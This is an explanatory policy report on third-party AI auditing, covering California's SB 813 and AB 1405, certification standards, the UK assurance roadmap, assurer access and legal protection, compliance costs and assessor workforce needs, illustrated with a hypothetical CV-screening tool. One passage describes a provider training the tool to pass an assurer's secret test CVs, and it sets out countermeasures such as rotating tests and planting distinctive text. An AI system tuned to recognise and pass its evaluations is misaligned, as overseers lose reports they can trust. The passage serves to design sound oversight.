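On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates an official status for expert auditors, and AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register. Virginia has also begun work on rules for auditors through HB 797.

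The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over misleading reports or poor cyber security. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence.

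SB 813 expressly lets the assessed company pay for the assessment, at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, require companies to rotate auditors, or give auditors a right of access to company records. It also doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations.

A company may still want an audit, because SB 813 makes an audit that followed an identified standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. This rewards careful companies, but it could also help a company that bought a shallow audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Whether that happens in California will depend mostly on how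 demanding the standards are. The working groups that help identify those standards will include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

AB 1405 is stricter about who can carry out audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must sign and date their reports, and they can't take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. State-licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules.

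The legislature weakened one safeguard between versions. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its digest, the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

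Registration also doesn't prove that an auditor is skilled. The digest requires auditors to provide information about themselves but doesn't mention an exam. An audit is "covered" only if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains. If the CV company bought an audit only to satisfy a customer's contract, the auditor might not have to register.

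The software association BSA argued that a state scheme for verification organisations was premature, even after the legislature had dropped plans for a state commission that would set safety standards. BSA also feared that California's rules would differ from national and international ones, according to Xinhua. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept equivalent audits where practicable. OpenAI supported both laws, but neither obliges it to hire an auditor, so its support doesn't show how it would react to a compulsory audit by someone it hadn't chosen.

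### Certification bodies and the British plan

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 already sets international requirements for one kind of AI auditor, the bodies that certify AI management systems (the policies and procedures by which a company controls its use of AI). It builds on a general standard for certifiers that forbids them to sell advice on management systems and requires them to carry out surveillance audits at least once a year. A national accreditation body can check whether a certifier follows these rules.

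This is closer to a working system of supervision than anything California has yet, but the certificate covers the organisation and not its products, so a company with a biased tool could still hold one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* adds that the standard deals with the certifier's impartiality but has no rules on shared technology or tamper-evident records. The company still chooses and pays its certifier.

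The UK government wants to develop AI assurance as a profession before licensing it. In its 2025 roadmap, it planned to convene professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need and work out what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A shared list of the information assurers need could quickly ease some of the access problems that assurance firms have reported.

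The roadmap dates from the government of 2024–2026, so its progress depends largely on whether later governments continue the work. A voluntary code also can't stop an incompetent firm from selling assurance.

| Scheme | What it asks of assurers | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Expertise, management of conflicts and a yearly report, for those that want official status | No duty on companies to hire them; no right of access |
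| California AB 1405 | Registration, signed reports and objectivity, for audits of compliance with state law | No exam in the digest; no gap before joining a client |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Competence and impartiality in certifying management systems | No verdict on individual products |
| UK roadmap | A voluntary code of ethics and a description of skills | No licence; no power to remove bad assurers |

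### Protecting what the assurer sees

For continuous assurance of the CV tool, an assurer needs standing access to the change history, the current configuration, the logs and some of the employers' results. It also needs to send test CVs that the provider can't distinguish from real ones. With this access, a careless assurer could leak the scoring instructions to a competitor or applicants' details to criminals, and a permanent connection gives hackers another way in.

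Developers tend to want to control the terms of outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says these assessments complement the work of developers' internal teams "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an investigation if they find something worrying. A developer has good reasons to restrict who can copy its model, but if it also decides which questions are appropriate, the assurer may never find the worst problems.

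Companies can protect most trade secrets without refusing access. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" that takes no part in commercial decisions often examines the target's confidential records in a secure room. An AI assurer could work the same way, on the provider's premises or on monitored laptops. Several specialists could each see part of the system, so that no one person could steal all of it. Splitting access is slower and makes problems that involve more than one part easier to miss, so the lead assurer still needs an overall view.

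Personal data often doesn't have to leave the provider, because a script can return only the totals, as with the employers' records. The assurer should leave out very small groups, since a table that shows one rejected applicant over 60 at a café could identify that person. For a disputed rejection, the assurer may have to read the CV, but it can do so without seeing the applicant's name or keeping a copy.

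The assurer also needs to keep its test CVs secret, because a provider that sees them can train the tool to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission. The risk is greater under continuous assurance, because an assurer that sends the same 200 CVs every week gives the provider many chances to recognise them. The assurer should replace some of the CVs regularly and hold others back for scheduled reviews. It can also plant distinctive text in the tests and later check whether the model has learned it.

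Some technology can protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, a system that runs tests inside protected hardware so that neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. The trial used only small models that weren't in commercial use. Another method, a zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a statement about its model mathematically without disclosing the model. This method is still too slow for large-scale use. People must also choose the right statement to prove, because even a flawless proof that the tool meets a poor fairness measure would be of little use to applicants.

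Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it couldn't see. This rule gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it requires a quick and neutral way to settle disputes. Otherwise an assurer could punish a provider for protecting applicants' privacy, or a provider could delay the audit until the findings were no longer useful.

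### Legal protection for good-faith assessors

An assurer that publishes bad news about a rich company may face a lawsuit it can't afford. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, will refuse to audit the riskiest systems for this reason. A company can also suspend independent researchers' accounts for tests that break its terms of service, including tests of whether the safeguards work.

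Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would stop a company from suing people for testing its products or closing their accounts. To qualify, testers would have to work under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and not steal or misuse sensitive information. Companies could offer much of this now by changing their terms, as many already do for people who report security flaws. The EU's Code of Practice offers similar protection by banning retaliation against outside evaluators.

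The protection shouldn't cover careless work. If an assurer skipped the agreed tests and a hospital relied on its favourable report, immunity might leave injured patients with nobody to sue, and would give the assurer less reason to run the tests next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore oppose blanket immunity and any arrangement that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor liable. It would make sense to protect assurers from companies embarrassed by their honest criticism, but keep them liable to people who relied on a negligent approval.

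California has so far given assurers little legal protection. AB 1405 protects audit-firm employees who report wrongdoing, so a junior auditor could expose a partner who softened a report to please a client. But SB 813 gives verification organisations no safe harbour against lawsuits from the companies they assess. An assurer in California would have to negotiate that protection in its contract with the company deciding whether to hire it.

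## What continuous assurance costs assurers and developers

Under continuous assurance, the maker of the CV tool would pay the assurer's fee, and its staff would have to document the tool, monitor it and answer the assurer's questions. Some new versions would also reach customers later. Employers, assurers and regulators would have costs too. Estimates of these costs vary enormously, largely because people disagree about how much of this work companies already do.

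### What providers pay

The most quoted figures come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the European Commission. The study estimated that a new quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, points out in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount.

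The study also estimated that compliance could add 17% to spending on an AI system. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, apparently applied that figure to all AI investment and warned of costs above €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and that the 17% estimate is for a company that doesn't already do anything the Act requires.

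The disagreement about quality management systems is harder to settle. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left these systems out of their own estimate on the grounds that most AI companies had one. A company that makes heart monitors probably does, but a ten-person start-up that sells a CV tool is much less likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) kept the original cost totals for high-risk systems, up to €100–500 million a year for providers' compliance and about €100 million for verification. It added that both would rise by about 34% without harmonised standards. That 34% is an average from a survey in which 40% of companies gave no figure, and it can only be reached by counting those companies as expecting no increase. Among the companies that gave a figure, the average was around 57%.

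BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists the prices that BSI, a British certification company, plans to charge for assessments under Annex VII. BSI was still working towards designation as a notified body for AI when it published the list. If the Commission extended Annex VII to hiring tools, the CV company's first-year bill might look like this, assuming ten days on its quality management system and ten on the tool.

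| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Application, up to ten sites | Fixed fee | €6,535 |
| Quality management system | 10 days at €2,390 | €23,900 |
| Documentation, data and model | 10 days at €4,356 | €43,560 |
| Annual fee, with five hours of support | Fixed fee | €2,720 |
| Discount for a small company | 15% | −€11,507 |
| Total | | €65,208 |

The continuing work could soon cost more than this. If four new versions a year each needed five days of technical review, the reviews would add €74,052 a year after the discount. BSI also offers a "dedicated" review with more predictable dates for €10,925 a day, two and a half times the standard rate.

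Firms that sell compliance services publish higher estimates, and they benefit if customers expect the work to be difficult. SoftwareSeni's *Technology Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance* puts the set-up cost for recruitment software at €280,000 to €380,000, including €40,000 to €60,000 for bias testing. Standard Intelligence estimates €350,000 in the first year for a small organisation with one high-risk system, and €155,000 a year afterwards. The German AI Association, an industry group, puts annual operating costs at €300,000 and certification at more than €200,000, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

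Much of this money goes toward complying with the Act, which a company would have to do even if no outsider checked its work. *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, a draft guide from one company, Bauer Group, roughly estimates that a high-risk system takes 268 to 536 hours of staff time if the company assesses it alone, and 400 to 800 hours or more if a third party does. By this estimate, outside assessment adds about 50% to the staff time, before any fee.

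Delay is harder to price, and it also harms people other than the provider. Suppose a new version of the CV tool would wrongly reject 20 fewer applicants a week, but the assurer needs three weeks to approve it. In that time, the provider might lose a few sales, and another 60 people would lose their chance of an interview.

### How much time an assessment takes

The main burden on deployers is staff time, which the Commission's totals leave out because they cover only providers' duties. If 200 employers each spent two hours a month collecting records for the CV tool's assurer, that would total 4,800 hours a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. Software could send most of the figures automatically, but somebody would still have to explain what recruiters do with the scores.

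Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried out a framework that relies heavily on such explanations. It has a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people a system affects, a rubric that grades both the process and its results, and a report template. They used it on a large company's tool for tagging business documents, where they interviewed four employees, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people. Each interview lasted one to two hours. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their views on the framework.

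The interviews uncovered real problems. One of the document tool's designers described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company had already abandoned the tool. At the housing agency, a future user could not get concrete information about the tool's effects on people. But some staff without technical training struggled with the questions, and both organisations had lost knowledge when team members left.

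Participants expected assurance to be difficult to scale. They suggested limiting it to high-risk uses, asking people fewer questions about stages they knew little about, and replacing some interviews with emails. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure costs. Their interviews took 4 to 14 hours per system, but this is only a small part of the work, since the researchers didn't examine any data, models or test results. Many teams in Singapore's pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on technical testing. Kim and colleagues would ideally repeat the process after each stage of development. Over the seven stages in their interview plan, the housing agency's interviewees would spend 49 to 98 hours answering questions. PwC, which sells assurance, helped fund the research, although the findings about effort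 do little to promote its business.

### What assurers and regulators pay

Assurers spend most of their money on people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That seems excessive for a CV tool, where one specialist could cover several roles, but more reasonable for a frontier developer. Chiodo also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, so a thorough audit takes developers' time as well as auditors'.

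The assurer also has to pay for computing power, secure equipment, and insurance in case someone sues over a negligent approval. Standing access adds staff costs, because people have to maintain the connection and respond to alerts even in months when nothing changes. Many of these costs are similar for an assurer with three clients and one with thirty. This favours big assurance firms and could leave providers with few assurers to choose from.

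Regulators need experts of their own. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 50 more people to enforce the rules for the AI systems it was about to supervise. These included at least 230 systems and up to 100 more within online platforms. The Commission calculated that national authorities would need at least 117 people to supervise them, compared with 55 if supervision were centralised.

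It valued those national staff at about €30 an hour, or €60,000 a year. BSI charges €545 for an extra hour of support. Much of that fee covers overheads and profit, but a regulator that offers €60,000 may still struggle to hire people who can judge BSI's work.

### Why 524 firms don't mean 524 assurers

The UK looks well supplied with assurers. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly the value of their output minus the cost of what they buy in).

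But the 524 firms include 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and most of those are small. DSIT also counts consulting, training and software tools as assurance, so even a specialist may never have tested a model. Some of the diversified firms probably can test one, so 84 isn't an accurate count of the firms able to test models either.

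The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives "over 524" companies in its foreword and 161 assurance firms in its introduction, without explaining the difference. It acknowledges that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. To learn whether the UK could support a mandate, the government would have to ask each firm how many products it had independently tested in the past year and how many qualified people did the work.

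### The medical device bottleneck

The EU's medical device rules show what can happen when a law requires assessments faster than companies and assessors can complete them. The rules took effect in May 2021 and gave manufacturers until May 2024 to get new certificates for most devices already on sale. Too few assessors, known as notified bodies, had approval under the new rules, and many manufacturers weren't ready. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

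By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The difference is not the number of pending applications, because one application can produce several certificates and some applications failed. For a new certificate covering both a product and its maker's quality management system, 51% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months after signing a contract, and 31% took 19 to 24 months.

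Manufacturers caused much of the delay. In a Commission survey from August 2025, they accounted for an average of 58% of the time and notified bodies for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies told the Austrian institute that more than half of the applications they received were complete. More assessors would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

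Notified bodies also had to deal with 9,724 applications for changes to existing certificates, almost 30% of the total. AI products usually change much more often than hip implants, so changes would probably make up a larger share of an AI assurer's work.

The workforce that assesses medical devices has started to shrink after years of growth. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts the equivalent of 3,358 full-time assessors and 741 contractors at 41 notified bodies. The number of employed assessors fell by 8% in 2025 and the number of contractors by 21%. Continuous assurance work recurs every year, so firms would have less reason to hire for a deadline and cut staff after it.

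Team-NB warns that the AI Act could create another bottleneck because notified bodies may be unable to start applying for designation until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate them and assess medical AI before August 2028. The temporary approval for existing bodies should help, but it doesn't cover hiring tools.

### How many assessors a mandate would need

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the workforce that continuous assurance would require:

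assessor-days per year = products × (initial days ÷ years of validity + reassessments per year × days for each + days reviewing monitoring)

The Commission estimates that up to 7,425 companies might have to register high-risk systems. It assumes that a third of the EU companies using AI also develop it, and that a tenth of those make high-risk systems. The estimate leaves out the smallest companies and providers outside the EU. The sum below gives each of the 7,425 companies one product and makes these assumptions:

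- an initial assessment takes 20 days and lasts four years, like an Annex III certificate
- each reassessment after a change takes five days
- reviewing the monitoring results takes half a day a month
- an assessor works 200 days a year.

With four reassessments a year, each product needs 20 ÷ 4 + 4 × 5 + 6 = 31 days. The last columns assume that providers can reuse an independent evaluation of the underlying model, which cuts the initial assessment to 14 days and each reassessment to three.

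| Reassessments a year | Days per product | Assessors needed | Days per product with reuse | Assessors needed with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 594 | 12.5 | 464 |
| 4 | 31 | 1,151 | 21.5 | 798 |
| 12 | 71 | 2,636 | 45.5 | 1,689 |
| 24 | 131 | 4,863 | 81.5 | 3,026 |

Reassessing AI products 24 times a year, without reusing earlier assessment work, would take more assessors than the 4,099 employees and contractors in Team-NB's survey. It would take about seven times as many assessors as reassessing them once a year.

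The number of reassessments affects the total time far more than the length of the first assessment. Doubling the initial 20 days would add five days per product per year, while increasing reassessments from four to twelve would add 40. A provider can still release new versions often if most of them don't trigger an outside review. For a product with twelve releases a year, an advance plan that let eight go ahead on the provider's own tests would save 40 days, compared with 25.5 days from reusing model evidence.

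Reuse requires somebody to evaluate the models. If 20 models each needed 500 days of work a year, evaluating them would take another 50 assessors. Reuse would still save time in every row of the table, though it would save little with only one reassessment a year.

The yearly averages also don't show busy periods. If a supplier gave 40 working days' notice that it was retiring a model used by 2,000 products, reassessing them all in that time would take 250 assessors working on nothing else.

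At BSI's two standard day rates, the case with four reassessments and no reuse would cost €550 million to €1 billion a year. The initial assessments alone would cost €89 million to €162 million, fairly close to the Commission's €100 million for verification. The continuing work accounts for most of the difference between the total and the Commission's figure, so a government that wants continuous assurance shouldn't rely on a budget for one-off checks.

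### Small firms and competition

Small firms would find these costs hardest to bear. Even with BSI's 15% discount, 31 days of assessment would cost €63,000 to €115,000, or 6% to 11% of revenue for a company with €1 million in annual revenue. A company with €100 million in annual revenue would pay full price, or about 0.1% of its revenue.

Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, cited a warning by Renda and colleagues that the upfront cost "could effectively impose an entry barrier to the market" for smaller companies. Some businesses might leave the market. Bauer Group's draft guide tells staff not to offer a product in the EU if it is high-risk and needs third-party assessment. In medical devices, about two-thirds of manufacturers in Team-NB's survey are micro or small businesses. RAPS reports that a study for the Commission found more than half of EU companies in that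 sector had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Whether patients benefit depends on whether the lost products were unsafe or were safe but unprofitable to certify.

Large AI suppliers could gain a further advantage. A supplier that also sells its own hiring tool already has the model's test results, but the competing CV company has to ask for them. If the supplier answers slowly, the CV company's reassessment takes longer.

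Independent assurance could help a good small company prove itself. DSIT's focus groups found that people judge technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands, recommendations and certification marks. A start-up could earn a certification mark sooner than it could build a familiar brand. This works only if customers trust the mark and the start-up can afford it.

Exempting smaller businesses would largely defeat the purpose of the mandate. Under the Commission's assumptions, about 7,000 of the 7,425 companies are small or medium-sized. That share is probably too high, since larger companies use AI more, but an exemption would still cover most providers. A faulty triage assistant also endangers a patient just as much when it comes from a small company as from a large one.

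Simplifying paperwork does less damage, but it also saves less money. The Commission estimated that simpler documentation would save about €2,000 per system for companies just above the medium-size limit. It expected 1,250 companies to benefit, although its stated assumptions give only about 520.

### Reducing the load without emptying the check

Automation saves the most time if it shortens reassessments. In the four-reassessment case, cutting all monitoring review would save only six of the 31 days, and nobody would read the monitoring results. If software reran the standard tests overnight and cut each reassessment from five days to two, the total would fall to 19 days and a person would still judge the results. Some of the time saved should go to checking the software. The UK government's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools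 may use measures that could result in harm.

Assurers can also accept one another's evidence. BSI considers an existing ISO 42001 certificate, which covers a company's management of AI, when deciding how many days its assessment needs. This is a sensible way to avoid asking the same questions twice, provided the certificate covers the team that makes the product.

Another option is to review a random sample of releases. Suppose the CV tool has twelve releases a year and the assurer examines three, without telling the provider in advance which ones. The work falls from 71 days to 26, and the provider still has to prepare every release for a possible review. But a bad release would have a three-in-four chance of not being reviewed immediately. Random checks therefore suit routine edits, but the assurer should always review a change that would let the tool reject applicants by itself.

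A government could phase in the duty, starting with products that could kill or seriously injure someone. If each product were reassessed four times a year, a first group of 1,000 products would need about 155 assessors. The regulator could add other groups as more assurers qualified, and staggering the application dates within each group would help avoid a last-minute rush. Phasing by risk would leave applicants unprotected for longer than patients, but applicants would also go unprotected if the government set a date that it had to keep postponing.

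Public money could help small firms, but subsidising half of all fees in the four-reassessment case would cost €275 million to €500 million a year. Funding the 20 shared model evaluations would cost about €44 million at BSI's technical rate and, on the same assumptions, save providers up to €307 million in fees. The CV company would also no longer have to rely on the test results its supplier chose to share.
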